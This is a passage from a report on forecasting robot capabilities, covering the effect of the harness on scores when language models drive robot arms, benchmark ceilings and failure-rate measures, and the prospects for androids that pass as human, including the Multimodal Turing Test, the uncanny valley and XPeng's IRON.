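| 30 November 2026 | 106% | 75% | 69% |
| 31 January 2027 | 235% | 90% | 79% |
| 31 March 2027 | 503% | 97% | 82% |

In the middle of the measured period, the curves are less than three percentage points apart. If scores in individual trials have a standard deviation of 35 points, an average over 120 trials has a standard error of about three points, so the experiment could hardly distinguish the curves. The exponential summarized those three months reasonably well, but it can't support a projection even two months further.

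### How much the harness changes the score

A month later, a team at Apple published results that don't fit on Leet and colleagues' curve. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) connected Opus 5.5 to a real arm through a new harness, AMP1. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of 108 trials across 12 tasks. Two robot models trained on demonstrations, FLUX 3 Action and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, succeeded in 49 and 30 trials, respectively.

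The same model, Opus 5.5, had scored at most 48.3% in Leet and colleagues' tests. AMP1 gave it depth measurements, software that separated the scene into objects, and a way to write programs that each moved the arm through a series of positions. AMP1 also didn't limit it to 40 actions. The tasks were different too, so comparing the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of the harness.

RoboLab-120, a benchmark of 120 simulated tasks, allows a closer comparison. On the same 30 tasks, Opus 5.5 succeeded 84.7% of the time with AMP1 and 25.3% with another team's harness, which asked for one small movement at a time and didn't allow programs. Berman and colleagues had already concluded that a model's score depends as much on the robot and the interface as on the model. A forecaster who plots scores against model release dates attributes all of the change to the models, although an older model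 might do much better with a harness written after its release.

Practice can also raise a score without a new model. Bagherieh and colleagues let Opus 5.5 keep a folder of notes and programs while it practised RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks, with at most 48 practice attempts at each. In the mahjong task, for instance, it compared a failed attempt with a successful one and worked out that the tile had to stand the right way up. On new layouts, its success rate across all the tasks rose from 26.4% to 84.1%, although the second figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers repeated the practice five times for each task and tested the best run. At one doubling every 53.9 days, an improvement of that size would take three months.

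Bagherieh and colleagues also tested 13 models with the same harness, which gives a rough check on the logistic projection. On RoboLab-120, Opus 4.5 succeeded 35.2% of the time and Opus 5.5, released about ten months later, succeeded 82.8% of the time. The odds of success rose nearly ninefold, doubling about every 96 days. At that rate, Leet and colleagues' best score would reach 95% in November 2027 instead of March. Two models from one developer are weak evidence, and RoboLab's defects lower the newer model's score. Still, the slower rate suggests that progress may have been unusually fast in the summer of 2026, or that the unequal testing made it look faster than it was.

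RoboLab-120 also has problems that limit how high a model can score. The best model, Argon, failed 173 of 1,200 attempts with the standard instructions. Bagherieh and colleagues trace 121 of those failures to the benchmark, either because a standard gripper could not hold the object or because the scoring program rejected a correct result. On the 95 tasks without such problems, Argon succeeded 96.2% of the time. Better models could raise the overall score of 85.6% only slightly, so a forecaster who saw the curve flatten might wrongly conclude that progress had stopped.

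### Why neither date is a forecast of human-level dexterity

A score of 95% on Leet and colleagues' tasks would mean that robots nearly always stack bowls and cap a pen within 40 actions. People do these tasks in seconds and almost never fail, so even a perfect score on the benchmark would be far below human ability.

It also leaves out speed. Argon, which had the highest score, was the slowest of the nine models. It averaged one stage every 8.5 minutes and sometimes held an arm in a strained position for so long that a motor overheated. GPT-6 Astra on its fastest service completed a stage every 1.1 minutes but cost $4.51 per stage, compared with $0.97 for Argon.

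The tasks use simple grippers and mostly involve picking things up and putting them down. They do not test the skills at the centre of the dispute over touch, such as turning an object within the fingers or finding a key in a bag. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes an exploratory study in which Opus 5.5 controlled two simulated arms without any robot training. The model chose its next steps well and coped with new layouts and open instructions, but handled contact with objects poorly. Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in Astra. Better planning may therefore explain much of the rise in scores. If so, the rise would slow once only the contact problems remained.

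Bagherieh and colleagues' results count partly against this. Their robot pushed a bowl over an edge onto a plate because the gripper was too small to hold it, and used a wooden spoon to tip over a bottle it couldn't reach. Planning can make up for a clumsy gripper more often than one would expect from a list of missing skills. But the model can't change a movement once the arm has started it, so a slipping or moving object may be lost before the model's next reply. *Embo-Harness* (2026) reports a lower success rate on real arms, 15 of 20 trials over four tasks, which is another reason not to treat 104 of 108 as typical.

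The projection also does not account for transfer to new settings. All six tasks come from one benchmark, in which the same pair of arms handles everyday objects on a table, so the March 2027 date cannot be used to predict when a robot will cope with an unfamiliar home.

### Measures without a ceiling

A forecaster can avoid much of the trouble with percentages by measuring something that can keep growing past human level, such as the time between failures. A robot that fails four times in 108 trials fails an average of once every 27 trials. If its failure rate halves three times, its success rate rises from 96.3% to 98.1%, 99.1% and 99.5%, which looks like a plateau. But the number of trials per failure doubles each time, from 27 to 54, 108 and 216, and this is the number that matters to someone who wants to leave a robot alone in the house.

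In Bagherieh and colleagues' trials, a successful attempt took 280 seconds on average. The arm moved for 69 seconds and waited for the model for the other 211. Forecasts of speed need a separate trend for each part. If the model became ten times faster and the arm stayed the same, an attempt would still take 90 seconds, about a third of the original time. Faster chips and models can shorten the wait, but faster movement needs better motors and a safe way to use them near people.

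Leet and colleagues' speed figures also show how fragile such trends are when they rest on few records. The fastest configuration completed 12.4 stages an hour in July and 54.4 in September. Those two end points imply that speed doubled every 27 days, but the line the researchers fitted through four records gives a doubling time of 45.4 days, an estimate they call exploratory.

Task length could work as a measure of difficulty for chores made of similar steps. Researchers could time people folding 5, 20 and 80 towels, then find the pile size that a robot finishes in half its attempts. Larger piles would take longer and be harder because errors accumulate, as METR's method requires. The result would apply only to towels, and combining it with a horizon for wiring plugs would bring back the problem that some very short tasks are among the hardest.

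Even with the right measure, the forecast date would depend on the growth rate. If the Apple team's robot worked continuously and each attempt took 280 seconds, it would fail about once every two hours. A household might want no more than one failure in 1,000 hours, or roughly one a year for a robot that works three hours a day. Reaching that would require about nine doublings of the time between failures. Those doublings would take 16 months at one every 53.9 days, but 15 years at one every 20 months, the rate METR found for Tesla's self-driving. Neither rate comes from robots doing housework, and nobody has published a series of failure times that would show which is closer to theirs.

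## A robot that passes for a person on sight

The most demanding forecast in this field concerns an android that the public can't tell from a person. It would need a convincing body as well as convincing behaviour. Metaculus users expect one in the 2050s. The robots that have come closest so far convinced people only in very short or staged viewings.

### The Metaculus forecast

In Metaculus' *When will a humanoid robot be created* (2023), users forecast when a humanoid will exist that the general public judges indistinguishable from humans. When 63 people had answered, their combined forecast looked like this:

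| Chance that it has happened | By |
|---|---|
| 25% | January 2037 |
| 50% | February 2050 |
| 75% | June 2073 |
| 87% | January 2100 |

These dates imply that the chance of success in each year until 2100 is between 2% and a little over 3%, if nobody has succeeded before then. This resembles the forecast people would give if they thought success was possible but had no idea when it would come. If they expected a particular technology to mature at a particular time, they would concentrate the probability around that date.

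By late 2025, the Metaculus median had moved six and a half years later, to August 2056, although only three more people had forecast, bringing the total to 66. Some of the original forecasters may have changed their minds, and because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, a few active users can move the median a long way. The question also had far fewer forecasters than the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, which had 525. The android question may stay open until 2100, so many of its forecasters will never learn how well they did. The forecast is therefore reasonable evidence that a small group expects a long wait, but very weak evidence for any particular year.

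It is also somewhat at odds with other forecasts on the same site. In October 2026, Metaculus users expected the first general AI system in November 2030, nearly 26 years before the android. Both dates could be right if skin and muscles are much harder to make than intelligence. But an AI system that could do engineering research might also speed up development of the body, and the few people who forecast the android may not have accounted for that.

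The forecasters may not all have had the same event in mind. A robot that passes for a person from across a street and one that does so throughout a dinner party could both be called indistinguishable from a human, but the second is far harder to build.

### The fifty-year forecast of 2009

In *Human—Android Interaction in the Near and Distant Future* (*Perspectives on Psychological Science*, 2009), a psychologist and an AI researcher assessed how sophisticated androids were likely to be in 50 years. That date, 2059, is only three years after the Metaculus median, but the agreement is weak evidence because they described their article as speculation and 50 years is a round number that Turing had also chosen in 1950.

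Their list of obstacles is more useful. Nicholson said in *Human-Robot Relationships*, a Scientific American podcast, that the unsolved problems of the time included computer vision and locomotion. The two researchers thought understanding human emotion might always distinguish people from androids. They imagined a traveller with a cancelled flight who can't tell whether the airline's agent is a person, and suggested that the quickest way to find out might be an angry attack.

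Locomotion has improved the most, as the Beijing half-marathon showed, and vision is now good enough for language models to steer robot arms. Expressing emotion is only partly solved. Language models can write convincingly about feelings, but artificial voices often have the wrong tone, and an android would also have to show the right feeling in its face and posture at the right moment.

The angry attack might still work, partly because companies that plan to put robots in their showrooms, such as the Chinese carmaker XPeng, have little reason to build ones that lose their temper with customers. XPeng says its humanoid, IRON, can get angry, but the robot showed no anger at a live demonstration in November 2026 because the company wanted it to seem gracious, according to BGR's *Xpeng's New Iron Humanoid Robot Isn't A Toy* (2026).

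### The Multimodal Turing Test

A forecaster could follow progress towards a convincing android more easily by measuring its parts separately. Strathearn and Ma, in *The Multimodal Turing Test for Realistic Humanoid Robots with Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, propose a way to do this. A judge faces a robot and a person in the same room, with a solid screen between the two candidates. The test has four stages of five minutes each:

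- Appearance: the judge compares the candidates' features, including wrinkles, blemishes and the inside of the mouth.
- Movement: the judge chooses expressions and gestures from a list and tells a candidate to perform them.
- Speech: the judge plays a game of guessing which animal each candidate is thinking of, and compares their voices and mouth movements.
- Embodied AI: the judge questions each candidate for two and a half minutes on one topic, and the robot has to respond without human control.

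Builders can also test a single feature, such as a mouth, by covering the rest of the face. Judges who reject it explain what looked wrong, so the builders know what to fix.

Some rules make the test easier than real life. The human candidate has to trigger the sound of a motor when moving, so that the robot's noise doesn't give it away. A robot could therefore pass the movement stage and still be obvious in a quiet room. In the speech stage, a hidden person may supply the robot's voice, although a robot that needs this help can't go on to the final stage.

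The pass mark is also low. A robot passes the final stage if at least 30% of judges choose wrongly or say they are unsure. Suppose 70% of judges identify the robot and the other 30% are unsure. The robot passes, but if the unsure judges had to guess, only about 15% of all judges would pick it as the human, far below the 50% expected by chance.

Strathearn explained the test to general readers in *Can machines think?*. He argued that if an eye and a mouth can each pass, they should also pass together. This doesn't follow, because a judge can combine several weak clues into a strong one. The statistic d′, which measures how well listeners separate real voices from artificial ones, can show by how much. If the clues are independent and the judge uses them as well as possible, they combine as

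d′(whole) = √(d′₁² + d′₂² + … + d′ₙ²)

When a judge compares one robot with one person, the judge identifies the robot correctly with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve below a value. Suppose the skin, eyes, mouth and gestures each have a d′ of 0.5. A judge who sees only one of these features is right 64% of the time, so each feature fools 36% of judges, which is enough to pass. With all four in view, d′ rises to 1.0 and the judge is right 76% of the time. The complete robot therefore fools only 24% of judges and fails, even though each feature passes on its own.

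The calculation also leaves out errors of coordination. A robot's mouth and eyes might each move perfectly but start to smile half a second apart, and testing either one alone could not reveal this. The problem affects only the shortcut of testing parts separately, because the final stage of the Multimodal Turing Test examines everything together.

### The uncanny valley

In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as the robots become more human-like, until a robot is almost human and suddenly repels them. In his account, they warm to it again only when it is very close to a real person. This dip in liking is called the "uncanny valley".

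Maya Mathur and David Reichling found such a dip in 2016, when they asked people to rate photographs of 80 real robots' faces. Likeability rose as the faces became more human-like, then fell, then rose again for the most human-like faces.

Other experiments count against a general rule. *My Robotic Doppelgänger* (Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues, 2009) tested two predictions: that people like a highly realistic robot less than a human, and that movement makes the robot less likeable. The results supported neither. One of the researchers, Hiroshi Ishiguro, builds androids and so had an interest in the outcome. In *Perceived musicality in an android increases positive social attributions*, Lin and Schachner had an android move in time to music, which might have made it more unsettling by making it more human. Across two experiments with 352 participants, people judged the android more favourably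 when it seemed musical.

Mismatched features may explain the conflicting results better than overall realism does. In 2007, Jun'ichiro Seyama and Ruth Nagayama gradually changed artificial faces into real ones. Abnormally large eyes made the faces unpleasant, especially the realistic ones, but realism alone did not. If the same is true of robots, an error that nobody would mind in a plastic face could make a nearly lifelike one unpleasant. The last few errors would then be the most important to fix, and progress could seem to stall just before robots could pass for people.

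However, people can like an android, and even respond to it as they would to a person, without mistaking it for one. *Bridging the Mechanical and the Human Mind* describes an experiment in which participants copied the facial expressions of an android in the room with them, although they found it unsettling and knew it had no intentions. A video of the same android produced weaker mimicry, and only in people who found it human-like. The results of video tests may therefore not hold for a robot in the same room.

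The uncanny valley could also delay androids by discouraging companies from making them. SlashGear's *'Biomimetic AI Robot' Debuts In China* suggests the valley is one reason makers such as Boston Dynamics prefer metal and plastic. Robots that work in factories don't need human faces, so the money going into humanoids may do little to help develop realistic skin or eyes.

### Ishiguro's androids

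Ishiguro's laboratory at Osaka University has built some of the best-known androids. His Geminoids are copies of real people. ERICA, an android built to hold conversations on its own, has a face designed with computer graphics. *Asymmetric communication* describes a competition in which teams programmed an android based on ERICA to work as a sales clerk in a travel agency.

Ishiguro also adapted the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's Total Turing Test, which requires a machine to match people in appearance and behaviour as well as language. In one version, judges watched live video of a person and an android for two seconds and decided which was which. Strathearn and Ma report that 70% of participants identified the android's movements as human. They also cite critics who think two seconds is too short. In that time a judge sees a posture and perhaps one gesture, and the android doesn't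 have to react to anything.

For longer encounters, researchers often had a person control the android and speak for it, because software could not keep up a conversation. In 2015, *A truly human interface* described the social abilities of autonomous androids as severely constrained, and *The Body That Speaks* came to the same conclusion a year later. Language models have since removed much of this constraint. An android in 2026 can talk about almost anything, so its voice, face and movements are now more likely than its choice of words to reveal that it is a machine.

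### IRON and the suspicion of a person inside

On 5 November 2025, XPeng's robot IRON walked across a stage in Guangzhou so smoothly that people in the audience murmured that it was a woman in a suit, according to New Mobility News' *Xpeng cuts open Iron robot on stage* (2025). Many people on Chinese social media agreed. City News Service's *Too Human to Be a Robot* (2025) reports that the company's head, He Xiaopeng, released a video of the robot's insides the next morning, and that evening his staff switched IRON on in front of an audience and cut open the covering of its leg. Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot so lifelike* reports that some sceptics still suggested the suit held a person with a prosthetic leg.

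Response.jp's *XPENGヒューマノイド「IRON」第2世代、人間らしさを追求した筋肉・皮膚の再現方法とは* (2026) gives XPeng's account of how it made IRON look human. The engineers used recordings of human movement to set the relationship between the waist, pelvis and hips, and gave the robot a jointed spine. For the flesh, they tried sponge and silicone before settling on a hollow lattice, an idea they took from a toy lettuce. The lattice is softer where a joint compresses it and springier where the body has to stay firm. When the knee bends, the squeezed material moves into a space inside the leg, so the outline stays smooth.

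The soft lattice made the robot harder to train because XPeng found it very difficult to simulate. The company had to record how the real material moved and adjust the simulator to match before it could train the walking program by reinforcement learning. Other companies that want soft, lifelike bodies may face the same work.

The reaction to IRON is impressive but narrow evidence of realism. IRON had silver skin and a curved display in place of a face, so nobody mistook it for an ordinary person. Viewers thought a person might be hiding inside it, which means they found its walk and figure convincing. They saw it on a stage or in a video, walking a route its makers had chosen, and it didn't have to answer anyone. Some of them may also have suspected a hoax because they expected robots to walk badly. An experimenter would also have shown viewers real people in the same suit and counted how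 often they could tell them from the robot.

IRON fell during its first public showing, at a shopping centre. It walked steadily onto the stage, but some time later it lost its balance and fell on its face before staff could catch it, according to InfoCity's *Робот-гуманоид Iron от компании XPeng рухнул во время первого публичного показа* (2026). XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, compared the robot to a child learning to walk.

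In September 2026 XPENG announced that IRON had walked off its new production line by itself. Engadget's *XPENG's Iron humanoid robot walked out immediately after being assembled* points out that the walk shows little about whether the robot could get through a working day or deal with a customer who does something unexpected. Many other demonstrations have the same limitation. Mediafax's *Roboții prepară cocktailuri și aleargă la maraton* (2026) reports that Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, said most humanoids people see are under remote control or follow very specific routes and tasks.

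XPeng, one of the companies closest to reproducing a human walk, has since moved away from the human look to focus on what it thinks customers need more. Its vice-chairman, Brian Gu, told BGR in November 2026 that a humanoid "doesn't require a catwalk, or a curvy body". The company had also found that clothing could block the robot's sensors, dull its sense of touch and make it harder to cool. XPeng had sold no robots by then, and it plans to start mass production in January 2027 (XPENG, 2026).

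### Androids on sale

Two other Chinese companies still aim for full realism. DroidUp's Moya has a face that can smile and raise an eyebrow, and skin that stays between 32 and 36°C. The company says that Moya's walk is 92% accurate but has not explained how it measured this, according to The News International's *China launches world’s first biomimetic AI robot that feels human* (2026). Without a definition, the figure can't be used to plot a trend. Observers noticed that Moya's movements were stiff and its skin looked slightly plastic. It is expected to cost about $173,000.

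UBTECH's U1 series comes in a male and a female version. In *Chinese Company Unveils World’s First Full-Size Mass-Produced Ultra-Bionic Humanoid Robot*, Spooky (2026) reports the company's claims that the skin looks and feels real, the neck helps the robot reproduce up to 90% of basic human movements, and the lips follow its speech with a delay of under 20 milliseconds. UBTECH said it had more than 10,000 orders, at prices from $17,000 to $145,000. The orders show that people want lifelike companions, but not that the robots pass for human, because buyers know they are getting a robot.

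Both robots would be easier to recognise as robots by touch than by sight. Moya is 165 centimetres tall but weighs about 32 kilograms, and the U1 robots weigh around half as much as people of their size. Someone who hugged one or sat next to it on a sofa would probably notice how light it was. Lighter robots need less powerful motors and are safer if they fall on someone, so manufacturers have good reasons to keep them light.

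The eyes may improve sooner. Strathearn warns that a slight error in eye movement can give away an otherwise realistic robot. *Scientists created artificial, life-like muscles for humanoid robots* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes artificial muscles that can make a robot's eyeballs dart about.

Forecasters cannot yet plot a growth curve for these robots, because their makers publish percentages that measure different things and Ishiguro's two-second result comes from a different kind of test. It would be better to measure how long a robot can stay in a room with strangers before half of them realise it is a robot. Researchers could repeat the test every year at a fixed distance, with real people as a control. Like METR's time horizon, this measure could keep growing, from two seconds to two minutes and then two hours.

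### Why the whole arrives later than its parts

An android that passes at close range needs at least five things: a realistic appearance, natural movement, a convincing voice, good conversation, and skin and weight that feel right. Suppose that each has a 50% chance of being good enough by some year. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them are ready is

0.5⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 3%

If either all five parts are ready or none is, the chance of a complete robot is 50%. It can't be higher, because the robot can't be complete before its slowest part is ready.

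The truth probably lies between these extremes. Better AI would help with movement, voice and conversation at the same time, and perhaps with the design of new materials. Suppose that technology as a whole is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly. If it advances quickly, each component has a 90% chance of being ready, and if slowly, 10%. Each still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of having all five is now

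½ · 0.9⁵ + ½ · 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%

Requiring every component to be ready can delay the forecast date considerably. For five independent components to have a 50% chance of all being ready, each needs a chance of about 87%, since 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5. The length of the delay depends on how uncertain the forecaster is about each component. If each component's date follows a normal curve with a median of 2041 and a standard deviation of five years, the median for the whole android is less than six years later. If each component has the same 2041 median but a constant yearly chance of arriving from 2026, given that it hasn't arrived already, the median for the whole android is about 2070. The Metaculus forecast for the android roughly implies this second pattern.

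Conversation and voice are further along than the other three components. Language models have passed as human in typed conversations of up to 100 minutes, and cloned voices can fool listeners in short recordings. If both were already good enough, the chance of having the other three by the year in question would rise from 3% to 12.5%, still assuming independence. But neither has passed in a live, face-to-face meeting, where the words, voice and face have to fit together.

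The components also have to fit into one body, and the calculation assumes that they will. XPeng's engineers found that standard motors were too big for the curved body they wanted and had to design smaller ones. Realistic skin and clothing trap heat, and motors strong enough for a natural walk produce more of it. A company could therefore have every part working in the laboratory and still need years to build the android.

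A forecaster who expects each part by about 2041 could reach a date close to the Metaculus median of 2056 by assuming that progress on the parts is partly linked. Another could reach it by expecting every part except the skin within ten years. The median alone can't show which of these the 66 forecasters believed. The first forecaster would have to revise the date after a general advance in AI, and the second only after an advance in materials.
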